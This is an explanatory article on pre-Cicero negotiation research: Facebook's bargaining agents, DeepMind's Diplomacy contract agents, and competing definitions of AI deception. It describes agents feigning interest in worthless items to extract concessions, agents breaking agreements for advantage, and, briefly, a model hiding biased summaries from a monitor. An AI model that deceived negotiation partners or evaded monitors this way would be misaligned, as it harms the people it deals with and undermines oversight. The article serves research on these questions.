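# Negotiation and honesty research in game-playing agents before Cicero

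## The two games and what counts as deception in them

Research on automated negotiation studies programs that must reach agreements with others whose goals differ from their own. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built such programs, or agents, for games in which players talk or signal before they act. The designers scored the agents on points gained in a bargain or games won, and gave no credit for honesty itself. The work therefore bears on whether agents rewarded only for results will mislead other players, and whether those players can stop the deception by punishing it.

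Most of the evidence comes from two games. Facebook's researchers used a game of bargaining over books, hats and balls, and in 2017 they reported that their agents had learned to show interest in items that were worthless to them. DeepMind's researchers used the board game Diplomacy, and in 2022 they described agents that made agreements, broke them and punished one another for breaking them. Two smaller DeepMind experiments date from 2018 and 2020.

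### Dividing books, hats and balls

The bargaining game is a form of multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties divide several kinds of item, value them differently, and cannot see each other's values. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the players divided five to seven items, and each player had private values that added up to 10 points for the whole pile. Every item had some value for at least one player, and some items had value for both, so the players could never both score 10.

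Suppose the pile holds one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 1 point to Ann, each hat 3 and each ball 1. The book is worth 4 points to Ben, each ball 2 and each hat 0. If Ben admits that he has no use for the hats, Ann may assume she will get them and insist on a ball as well, which would leave her with 7 points and him with 8. Ben could instead open by demanding the hats, argue for a while, and then give them up, which are worth nothing to him, in exchange for the book and all three balls. He would then have 10 points and Ann would have 6.

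This move is feigned interest, which means asking for an item one does not value so that giving it up later looks like a concession. Ben takes a risk by doing this, because Ann may believe him and give him the hats while she keeps the balls, or the two may never agree, in which case both score zero. A player gains nothing by going back on a finished deal, because each player separately states the division they agreed on, and neither gets any points if the two statements conflict.

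### Diplomacy, silent and spoken

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power in 1901. Thirty-four provinces contain supply centres, which determine how many units a player can keep. Whoever holds a majority of the centres, 18 or more, wins.

Diplomacy has no dice and every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. Progress depends on support, an order by which one unit adds its strength to another's move. In an example from Bachrach and Kramár's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second red unit, in Picardy, supports the first, red takes Paris.

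The supporting unit may belong to a different player, which is why players negotiate. Each turn begins with private conversations. Then all the players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. A player who counted on an ally's support learns whether it came only when it is too late to change plans. The rules do not enforce promises. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like these, which do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody, and cannot be checked by the receiver when they arrive. Such talk can still carry information when the parties' interests overlap enough.

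Diplomacy players call communication "press", and the game has three forms. No-press Diplomacy allows no communication, so a player can signal only by moving units. Restricted-press play allows formal messages from a fixed list, such as an offer of peace between two players, which a program can read without understanding English. In full-press play, people can say whatever they like. The rules for moving units are the same in all three. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that talk affects the game only if it leads a player to write different orders. A researcher can therefore take a no-press agent, add a way of negotiating, and attribute the change in its results to the negotiation.

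Researchers had been writing Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, mostly with hand-written rules, and the programs played far worse than people. In 2019, DipNet, a neural network trained on records of human games, played much better than earlier programs. Later groups improved on it further, but all of these newer agents played without communicating. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents of this kind a formal protocol for making contracts, in which two players agree to limit their moves in the next turn.

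DeepMind's paper belongs with the work that preceded Cicero and is not a response to it, although it came out two weeks later. Meta announced Cicero on 22 November 2022, describing an agent that negotiated with people in ordinary English and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had entered more than one game in an online league. DeepMind's paper followed on 6 December. Its agents use no natural language and play only with other agents, and it cites Meta's earlier silent Diplomacy agents but not Cicero.

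### How the agents learned

Both laboratories began with imitation training, in which a model learns to predict what people said or did in recorded examples. Imitation produces plausible behaviour but often weak play. Lewis and colleagues found that their imitation-trained bargainers wrote fluent sentences but gave in too easily. Meta's engineers describe a similar weakness in Diplomacy. A human opponent could write that he was glad the agent had agreed to leave Paris when it had not. In the training data, such messages appear only where players really had agreed, so the agent might leave Paris even if the move was foolish.

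Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. In self-play, the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. This works extremely well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, but is less dependable where players must cooperate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues warn in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper on Cicero, that an agent trained through self-play may settle on habits that work with its copies but confuse people, including using language that no human can understand.

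The Diplomacy agents use a policy and a value function. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A value function estimates the reward each player can expect, which in Diplomacy is roughly the chance of winning. The agents need both because the game is too large to search exhaustively. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions in a turn at between 10^21 and 10^64, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. An agent therefore draws a few promising moves from its policy, simulates how the other players might move at the same time, and picks the move whose outcomes have the highest estimated value. Kramár and colleagues first trained these networks on human games, then improved them by reinforcement learning, and kept them fixed throughout the negotiation experiments.

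An agent that imitates people can be more honest than one that maximizes reward. Lewis and colleagues observe that the people in Facebook's recorded dialogues were generally honest, so a model that copies them gives a deceptive sentence a low probability. The same sentence may still lead to a high score, so an agent that picks its words by expected score may choose it.

### Wants, plans and promises

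"Dishonest" can mean several things in these games, and the experiments do not all concern the same one. A player can misstate what they want, as Ben does with the hats, or what they will do, as when they promise support while planning an attack. A player can also make an agreement in good faith and break it once the position on the board has changed.

People who have studied Cicero distinguish false promises from broken ones. In *AI Deception*, a survey that disputes Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. Bakhtin and colleagues encountered the same distinction when preparing their training data. A human player's orders might not match an earlier message because the message was a lie or because later conversation had changed the player's mind, and the researchers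 handled the two cases separately.

Applying this distinction to a machine requires knowing what it planned when it spoke. This is feasible with Cicero, which computed an intended move and wrote its messages to fit. DeepMind's contract-breaking agents are harder to classify because they agree to contracts exactly as the contract-keeping agents do and select their moves only after negotiation ends. When they agree, there is no chosen move to compare with the promise, although anyone who has read the code can predict that they will break the contract whenever that looks advantageous.

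The other players face a simpler version of this problem. They can see a supposed ally attack as soon as the orders take effect, but not whether the ally had planned it all along. In Facebook's game, Ann never learns what the hats were worth to Ben. Agents can only punish what they can see, so DeepMind's punishing agents respond to moves that break a contract, whatever the intent. Facebook's bargainers could not punish deception this way, because they kept their values private and met for only one deal.

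The games also allow different kinds of dishonesty. Facebook's agents wrote free text and could misrepresent what they wanted, but they could not profit by breaking a deal. DeepMind's contracts contain only commitments about moves, not statements about what a player values. Neither experiment can therefore be used to check the other's main result.

### Does deception require intent?

The definitions are unsettled even for humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted, and the dictionary's, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, has numerous problems. Most writers on AI agree that deception leads another party to a false belief, to the deceiver's advantage. They disagree about whether the deceiver must also intend that false belief, or at least have some model of what the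 other party believes.

Researchers who drop the requirement of intent borrow from biology, where signals can mislead and benefit the signaller without any thought behind them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adapts a definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, two researchers on animal communication. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. Kenton and colleagues add that withholding a signal can count too. Ben's behaviour clearly meets the definition, because Ann registers his demand for hats and gives something up to have it dropped, which would make sense if he valued the hats, but he does not. The definition is attractive because it can be applied without knowing what Ben was thinking, and researchers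 have no reliable way to establish what an AI system intends.

An obvious objection is that calling this deception treats a malfunction as a vice. A sarcastic commentary in Mind Matters (2020) complained that when ordinary software fails we call the failure a bug, but when AI software fails we may hear that it is "being deceptive." The requirement that the agent benefit partly answers this objection. Kenton and colleagues count an untrue signal as deception if it raises the agent's reward and as an error if it gains the agent nothing. Designers can tell which it is because they wrote the reward. This definition does not require harm to the receiver, so white lies count. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has a stricter definition, discussed in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), which requires that the sender benefit at the receiver's expense. The difference does not matter in Ben's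 case, because his extra ball comes out of Ann's share.

Broken promises are harder to classify. If a promise means "I will not attack you", an attack makes it false, whatever the player intended when making it. If it means "I do not currently plan to attack you", a promise made in good faith was true when the player made it, and breaking it later is disloyal but not deceptive. A definition of deception based on intent excludes such changes of mind, while one that ignores intent still has to settle what the promise meant.

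Park and colleagues also define deception without requiring that a system literally have beliefs or goals. They define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they hold that for managing risk, it is enough to ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. They do think there is a case that machines have beliefs. On functionalist theories of mind, a belief is whatever state plays the right part in producing behaviour, and a program could have one. On other theories, a belief requires a particular kind of internal representation, and they leave open whether AI systems have those.

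Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that beliefs matter to deception. Following earlier work on animals, they sort deception into levels. A stick insect deceives by its shape, which it cannot control. A dog that has learned to whine at the door, and then goes out to play, deceives its owner by habit. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Only this last, strategic kind worries them, and they write that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". The distinction matters in practice because developers can measure a bad habit and train it away, whereas a system that reasons about its overseers may work around the training.

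Under their fairly generous test, though, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it does. An experiment could therefore address much of the dispute. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. Similarly, one could pair a bargaining agent with a partner who already knows that the hats are worthless to the agent, and see whether the agent still demands them.

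Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", and claimed that their agents had learned it. Kenton and colleagues cite the same agents as a case of learned deception, but their definition doesn't require such a hypothesis. The agents' behaviour could easily meet this definition without meeting the stricter one. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar, more recent case, in which a model learned through reinforcement to include nationality bias in its summaries of loan applications without a monitor detecting it. The model might have been planning to conceal something, or it might have acquired a reflex for describing some applicants more harshly. Smith and colleagues guess, before any further investigation, that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow. The same reasoning seems to apply to Lewis and colleagues' agents at Facebook,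 which trained on an even narrower task.

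## How Facebook's 2017 bargaining agents were trained, and how well they bargained

Lewis and colleagues needed examples of people bargaining to build a bargaining agent, so they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paired them to play the game of books, hats and balls. After ten turns, a pair could give up and take zero points each.

The workers produced 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of a set of items and the values both players placed on them. The researchers held back 252 scenarios to test the agents on divisions they had not seen in training. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80 percent ended in agreement, and players averaged 6.0 points. Of the deals, 76.9 percent were Pareto optimal, which means that neither player could have gained points without the other losing some.

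Some of the workers bargained hard. Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show two of them trading final offers and threats to leave with nothing before one gives way. But the pay gave workers little reason to persist, since they earned 15 cents per dialogue and 5 cents more for a perfect score. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, warn that badly designed pay encourages crowd workers to settle quickly, and that anonymous strangers who will never meet again do not bargain as people do elsewhere. An agent trained on such dialogues will learn these habits too.

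### Imitating people

The researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example has three parts. The first is the player's goals, written as six numbers that give how many there are of each kind of item and what each is worth to that player. The second is the whole conversation as a single string of words, with markers to show which ones the player wrote and which the player read. The third is the final split, written as six numbers that give how many of each item each side receives.

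A recurrent neural network learned from these examples. It processes one word at a time and keeps a running numerical summary of everything so far. One component encodes the player's goals. Another uses those goals, the previous word and the running summary to assign a probability to every possible next word. It predicts the partner's words as well as the player's own, so the network can later simulate both sides of a conversation. When the conversation ends, two more components process it, one forwards and one backwards, and the network gives more weight to the words relevant to the deal. It then picks the most probable split that assigns every item to exactly one player.

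Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted what people did:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(x_t | x_0 … x_(t−1), g) − α Σ log p(o_j | x_0 … x_T, g)

In this formula, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, x_t for the word at position t, g for the player's goals, o_j for one of the six numbers in the final split, and T for the position of the last word. The first sum covers the words, and the second covers the splits, with a weight α, which the researchers set to 0.5. A word the network gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a word it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The formula doesn't include the number of points a player won, so the network learns as readily from people who bargained badly as from those who bargained well.

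One of Lewis's slides shows how easily the resulting agent gave in. The partner says it will take everything, and the agent replies that this sounds good. This happened partly because there are only a few ways to say yes but many ways to word a counteroffer, so even if people counter often, each particular counteroffer is less likely than "deal". When the agent talked to itself, 76 percent of its messages matched messages in the training data.

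### Rewarding good deals

To make the agent bargain for points, Lewis and colleagues started with two copies of the imitation network, agent A and agent B. A practiced negotiating with B, which stayed fixed. After each conversation, the researchers adjusted A according to its score, using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method from 1992.

Each word that A wrote counts as an action. Kwon and colleagues, who later used the same reward for agents whose actions were whole moves instead of words, write the credit for a single action as:

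R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the score A earned in that conversation and μ is the running average of scores so far, so a deal earns positive credit only if it beats the average. T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The discount factor γ, set to 0.95, gives more credit to words near the end. The method then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each word in proportion to its credit, or to lower it if the credit is negative.

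Suppose A has been averaging 6 points and now closes a deal worth 9. Its last word gets a credit of 3, and a word 20 places earlier gets 3 × 0.95^20, or about 1.1. If the talks had collapsed, the last word would have received −6, and every word A had used would have become less likely. The formula does not isolate the sentence that won the deal, so it works only over many conversations (Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086), as wording that tends to accompany good deals becomes more likely. It also treats an honest demand and feigned interest in a worthless item the same way.

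### The frozen partner and the "secret language"

Lewis and colleagues froze B because updating both agents had made their language drift away from English. The reward depends only on the deal, so two agents that adapt to each other can use any string of words, as long as their responses to it lead to points. B learned from human dialogues and, once frozen, responds usefully only to similar language, so the reward encourages A to keep using it.

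Freezing B did not fully solve the problem, because A could still stumble on odd strings that happened to draw concessions from B. The researchers therefore added an imitation update, on a batch of 16 human examples, after every four reinforcement updates. A small drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a network predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues note that the rise may partly reflect a change in what the agent chose to say rather than worse English.

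The drift became the most famous part of the project. In one exchange from the early experiments, an agent said "balls have zero to me" and kept repeating "to me", while its partner answered with strings of "i" and "everything else". BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traces how the story spread. Facebook published a blog post on 14 June 2017 and the paper two days later. A month after that, a design magazine included the exchange in an article about AI systems inventing languages, and technology sites copied the exchange widely. By the end of the summer, the story was that frightened researchers had shut the agents down. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*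 gave a milder version, in which the researchers "had to pause the experiment".

Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs in which the English had decayed and changed the training method. The dates support him, because Facebook's June blog post had already described the supposed emergency measure, keeping one model fixed to prevent this drift, a month before the alarming articles appeared.

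It is less clear whether the strange exchanges count as a language. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, explained at the time that an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five of an item, and Kahn translates one such line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." Lewis told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". In his slides, however, he presents the exchange as a training failure, and some of its lines end in long rows of full stops. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) treats ungrammatical output of this kind as a degenerate solution, a way of collecting reward that ruins the language. Nobody in these accounts reports checking whether the number of repetitions matched the number of items the agents then claimed, which one would want to know before calling it a code.

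He et al. avoided the problem by separating strategy from wording. Their agent learned to choose among a handful of moves, such as proposing a particular split, and a second component found a suitable human sentence to express the chosen move. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, did something similar inside a neural network. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only the part that decides what to say, not the part that puts it into words. When they adjusted the whole network, it could still get high scores, but its language got worse.

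### Looking ahead with rollouts

Reinforcement learning changes the network before bargaining starts. The team's other method, rollouts, uses extra computation to choose each message without changing the network. On its turn, the agent draws 10 candidate messages from the network. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, using the network to write both sides, and calculates how many points each ending would bring. It sends the candidate with the highest average score.

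For example, suppose the partner has offered a split worth 5 points to the agent. One candidate message is an acceptance, and all five of its simulations end with the agent scoring 5. Another is a demand for more. In two of its simulations the partner gives in and the agent scores 10, in one they compromise and it scores 7, and in two the talks fail and it scores 0. The demand averages (10 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 5.4 points, more than the 5 from accepting, so the agent makes the demand. The plain imitator would probably have accepted, since accepting is the more common reply.

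In the actual calculation, the agent also multiplies each simulated score by the probability that its network gives to the resulting split, because a deal earns points only if both sides state the same split. If the conversations after the demand were a little ambiguous and this probability were 0.9 in each, the demand would be worth 4.86, and a clear acceptance at 5 would be the better choice.

The agent has no access to its partner's values, even when it simulates the partner's replies. It predicts those replies from its own values and the dialogue so far, so the simulated partner behaves roughly like an average Mechanical Turk worker. The quality of a rollout therefore depends on how well the network predicts people's responses to a tough demand.

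### The scores

Lewis and colleagues compared four agents, the plain imitator and three versions that added reinforcement learning, rollouts, or both. Each bargained with the imitator and with people on Mechanical Turk, using held-out scenarios. The people believed they were talking to other people, and few seemed to realize they weren't. Each pair of scores below lists the agent's score first and its opponent's second. Failed talks count as zero in the "all dialogues" column.

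| Opponent | Agent | Score, all dialogues | Score, agreed deals only | Agreed | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 6.2 – 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Imitator | Reinforcement learning | 7.1 – 4.2 | 7.9 – 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitator | Rollouts | 7.3 – 5.1 | 7.9 – 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Imitator | Both methods | 8.3 – 4.2 | 8.8 – 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
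| Humans | Imitation only | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Humans | Reinforcement learning | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Humans | Rollouts | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Humans | Both methods | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Each method helped against the imitator, and using both helped most. The agent that used both scored nearly twice as much as its opponent and reached agreement more often than the other agents.

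The results against people were much weaker. The combined agent was the only one of the four to outscore its human partners, with 4.6 points to their 4.2. But it scored no higher than the plain imitator, which had 4.7, because it reached agreement only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for the imitator. The agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning had the best overall score against people, 5.2, but this was still below the 6.0 that people averaged with one another when the researchers collected their data.

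The combined agent earned 8.0 points per deal, so it needed to close about 59 percent of its negotiations to match the imitator's average score, and it fell just short of that rate. Its toughness lowered its partners' scores more than its own. People averaged 4.2 points when bargaining with the combined agent, compared with 5.8 with the imitator. The combined agent outscored its partners mainly because of this drop.

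Facebook's announcement nonetheless reported that its best agent, which combined both methods, had "matched" human negotiators, and the paper's introduction claims that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform imitators when negotiating with people. Both claims are defensible on some measures. The combined agent did about as well as its human opponents, and reinforcement learning narrowed the imitator's deficit against people from 1.1 points to 0.7. But reinforcement learning alone lowered the agent's own score, which it was supposed to maximize, from 4.7 to 4.3.

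Reinforcement learning did better in a second round of tests, in which Yarats and Lewis ran 1,415 new dialogues on Mechanical Turk with a carefully tuned network of the same general kind. The imitator scored 5.30 against people, reinforcement learning raised that to 6.01, and rollouts raised it to 6.99, while people playing each other scored 6.64. The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the details of training, and Lewis's slides describe it as sensitive to its settings. Rollouts came out ahead in both rounds. Yarats and Lewis give no agreement rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether the newer agents still drove people away.

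### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed talks to the agents' aggression. The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitator, and the combined agent tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. In an example from Lewis's slides, the agent says four times that it will take the balls and the hat. Its human partner asks whether it is reading the messages, then ends the talks. Yarats and Lewis later found that an agent trained in the 2017 manner sent an identical message twice in 12 percent of dialogues, compared with 1 percent for their redesigned agent.

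Repetition worked on the frozen imitator. As the agents became tougher, its agreement rate rose from 87.9 to 94.4 percent, while the human rate fell. When the imitator reached a deal with the combined agent, it got an average of 4.5 points. People who reached a deal with the same agent averaged 7.1, which suggests that they agreed when the split was good for them and otherwise refused. They lost points by refusing, but Lewis and colleagues write that people often preferred this to "capitulating to an uncompromising opponent", and that the imitator did not capture this preference well.

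The error affected rollouts as well as training. In the invented example above, the demand averaged 5.4 points, while accepting was worth 5. If one of the two simulated partners who gave in had walked away instead, the demand would have averaged 3.4, and the agent should have taken the 5 points. An agent that slightly underestimates how stubborn people are will make many demands it shouldn't.

People did walk away in the training data, where about a fifth of the dialogues ended without agreement, but the imitator rarely did. One likely reason is that few of the recorded workers had faced an opponent who refused to compromise, so the network had few examples to copy. The way the agents chose their words may also have contributed. Lewis and colleagues used a setting that in effect squares the probability of each word and rescales the results, which makes common choices more common. If a person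 would refuse one time in five at a point where a single word decided the matter, an agent with this setting would refuse about one time in seventeen.

The pay scheme could have exaggerated the difference by making people more willing to reject deals. When the researchers collected their data, only a perfect score earned the bonus, so a worker who turned down a 3-point deal lost no money. If the test dialogues paid the same way, people could reject a deal out of spite without losing money, and they might have put up with more if they had had something at stake.

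### Later work on the frozen partner

Kwon and colleagues studied the same game in 2021 and reached a similar diagnosis. Their agents exchanged simple moves such as "propose", "insist" and "disagree" instead of sentences, so their English could not drift, but reinforcement learning against a fixed partner still produced agents that badgered. Kwon and colleagues argue that the partner can't respond sensibly to badgering because its training data contains no examples of it. The partner can't punish badgering by ending the talks, so the learning agent never learns to avoid it.

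To fix this, the researchers let the partner learn too, but under supervision. Whenever the learning agent did something unfamiliar to the partner, an expert showed the partner how to respond, and the partner trained on that answer. The expert was itself a model, trained on a better set of human dialogues, though the researchers hoped to use people eventually. In tests with 101 human participants, the resulting agent got more for itself than one trained on a mixture of imitation and reinforcement, and its deals were more often Pareto optimal than those of an agent trained by reinforcement alone.

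Practising against a partner that is able to refuse can be enough to teach an agent to bargain sensibly. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to haggle as a buyer over the prices of real products. The seller was a fixed model that the researchers prevented from selling below cost. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. After a period of deadlock in which those offers kept failing and earned it nothing, it learned to concede sensibly and argue its case. Facebook's agents never had to get past such a deadlock, because their practice partner usually gave in.

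*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained modern language models on the books, hats and balls game. A model that practised against a frozen copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, reached agreement with that partner in 89.7 percent of games. It reached agreement in 59.6 percent of games with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model it had not trained against, and in 56.3 percent with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the quirks of one opponent rather than how to negotiate.

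Another of their results complicates this. A model that practised against a frozen DeepSeek did as well with GLM-5.2, which it hadn't trained with (88.4 percent), as with its training partner (86.4 percent). It did badly only with a copy of itself (46.2 percent). That could be overfitting, but it's also what one would expect when neither of two hard bargainers gives way. Training against a competent frozen partner may do much less damage than training against the weak one Facebook had in 2017.

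Researchers can also now train both sides without the models drifting away from human language. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 play one another and trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores, repeating the process ten times. In games with people, its score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and its agreement rate from 13.3 to 76.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and closing deals, and Liao and colleagues saw little sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics. Wang and colleagues trained two separate models together, each for its own reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original network. The pair reached agreement in 93 to 98 percent of games with outside models not involved in the training, which they could hardly have done if they were using a private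 code.

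## The evidence that the bargaining agents learned to deceive

In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues report "instances" of feigned interest and say that the agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". In their analysis, they refer to "numerous cases" and print one dialogue as an example.

Lewis and colleagues claim that their agent asked for a worthless item in order to give it up later, and that it learned to do this from reward rather than from the people it imitated. Their evidence is a transcript, which on its own can show only that the agent asked for the item and later gave it up.

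### The published dialogue

The combined agent, which used reinforcement learning and rollouts, was bargaining with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, which would have given the agent 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, writing that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent replied that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

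Both of the agent's proposals were worth 10 points to it, so it lost nothing by giving up four books, which is the pattern of feigned interest. But the agent never said that the books were worth anything to it, and its statement that it needed the hats was true. If it misled the person, it did so through what its demand implied. According to Facebook's announcement, players of the game have to draw such inferences, for example that someone who says they want the ball must value it highly.

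Nobody recorded whether this person drew that inference. The final offer was worth 6 points to them, the average score when people negotiated with each other, so they had good reason to accept it whatever they believed about the books.

The person made the only plainly false statement in the dialogue, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, as much as a hat. They may have meant that 2 points weren't enough, misread the screen, or played down the ball to get a better offer. Anyone who infers deception from a mismatch between what a player says and what the items are worth to that player would have to suspect the person too, although careless wording seems at least as likely.

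It is also unclear whether the opening demand helped. If the agent had asked only for the hats, the person might have accepted at once, or might have held out for one hat, which would have given them 8 points and the agent 5. Another dialogue in the same paper suggests that the agent could win without the trick. In that dialogue, the agent valued a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at nothing. It offered the balls in its first message, held out for the book and the hat, and again won by 10 to 6.

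Lewis and colleagues print three dialogues between the combined agent and a person, and in all three the agent first demands the books and hats, leaving the ball or balls for the person. In one, only the balls were worthless to the agent, so its demand was honest. In another, every item had some value to the agent, and the person had just asked for the books and hats. In the third, the books were worthless to the agent, and the researchers call this dialogue deceptive. An agent that tended to open by asking for books and hats would have produced all three, so the dialogues fit a habit at least as well as they fit a bluff. But three hand-picked dialogues can't establish such a habit, and the agent did not always open this way (in an example from Lewis's slides, it kept asking for the balls and the hat).

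### How often is "numerous"?

Lewis and colleagues don't say how many cases they found or how many dialogues they examined. They give no rate for the imitation agent or for people in the same scenarios. They also don't report checking whether the agent's requests for an item depended on the item being worthless.

These omissions matter because an agent can produce the pattern without bluffing. Suppose one of the three kinds of item is worthless to an agent, and the agent opens by claiming two kinds at random. It will claim the worthless kind two times in three. If it then has to give something up and gives up whatever it values least, each of those dialogues will look like feigned interest, and a researcher reading the transcripts would find numerous cases.

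### Four explanations

Lewis and colleagues favour a planned bluff as the explanation. Rollouts make this possible in a limited sense. If the simulated partner hands over both hats more often after a demand that also includes the books, the agent will choose that demand, and the simulated conversation that gave it a high score will include the agent's later concession of the books. The agent would then be anticipating the concession, although its designers gave it no separate component for tracking what its partner believes.

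The agent could also have picked the demand for the books by luck. The books are worth nothing to it, so demanding them is as good as an honest opening that is equally likely to secure the hats. The agent compares openings using only five simulations of each. If a message leads to 10 points 80 percent of the time and to nothing otherwise, the average of five simulations has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the demand could easily beat an equally good honest opening by chance.

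A second possibility is that the agent copied the tactic from people. In its announcement, Facebook called feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly" and in the next sentence said that the bot had discovered it. The best reply available to Lewis and colleagues is that people in the training data were generally honest, so the tactic more likely came from choosing messages by expected reward. But they mention this honesty only in a parenthesis, without figures, and the remark is about honesty in general rather than this tactic.

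Rollouts can also move an agent only so far from what it imitates, because the agent chooses among just ten messages generated by its network. A message with a probability of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of being among the ten. Rollouts can make a rare tactic much more common, but they can't make it frequent unless the network already generates it fairly often. Either people in the data used the tactic more than the researchers thought, or reinforcement learning had made it more likely, or the network was generating such demands for some other reason. Knowing how often each of the four agents used the tactic would have helped a lot in deciding among these explanations.

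One such reason is a greedy opening, in which the agent asks for a lot regardless of what the items are worth and then lowers its demands. Practice against a partner that usually gives in would encourage this. Newer systems also make opening offers that reveal little about what they want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over several attributes at once, and found that the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each attribute. The models could accurately work out their partners' preferences but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. These models are very different from Facebook's small network, but they show that a bargaining agent can make demands that look strategic with little strategy behind them.

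The agent may also not have learned well what its own values meant. Its network had only a few thousand conversations to learn from, and half of the imitation agent's deals with a copy of itself were not Pareto optimal. The combined agent clearly did better, but rollouts calculate scores from the true values, so they can correct for a network that gives those values too little weight. They correct only mistakes that lower the score, and asking for worthless books doesn't lower it unless the request endangers the deal. Such a network, combined with rollouts, would ask for the books at the start and insist on the hats at the end, as in the published dialogue.

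### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could test these explanations by running the agent many times with the same pile and the same partner, changing only the value of the books. They would set that value to zero in some runs and higher in others, and count how often the agent's first message asks for the books. They would run the same test on the imitation agent and on people. They could also retrain the agent against a partner that sees the agent's values, since bluffing such a partner gains nothing.

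| Explanation | Requests for worthless books | Compared with the imitator and people | After practice with a partner that sees its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned bluff | Common when conceding them can win something | More frequent than either | Requests become rare |
| Copied tactic | About as common as in the human dialogues | Similar to both | Little change |
| Greedy opening | As common as requests for valuable books | Possibly more frequent, along with demands for everything else | Little change |
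| Weak grasp of values | Nearly as common as requests for valuable books | Similar to the imitator, more frequent than people | Little change |

Researchers could also force the agent to open honestly and check whether its final scores fall. If they don't, demanding worthless items was not raising its scores. Facebook released its code and data in 2017, so other researchers could have run most of these tests with little effort.

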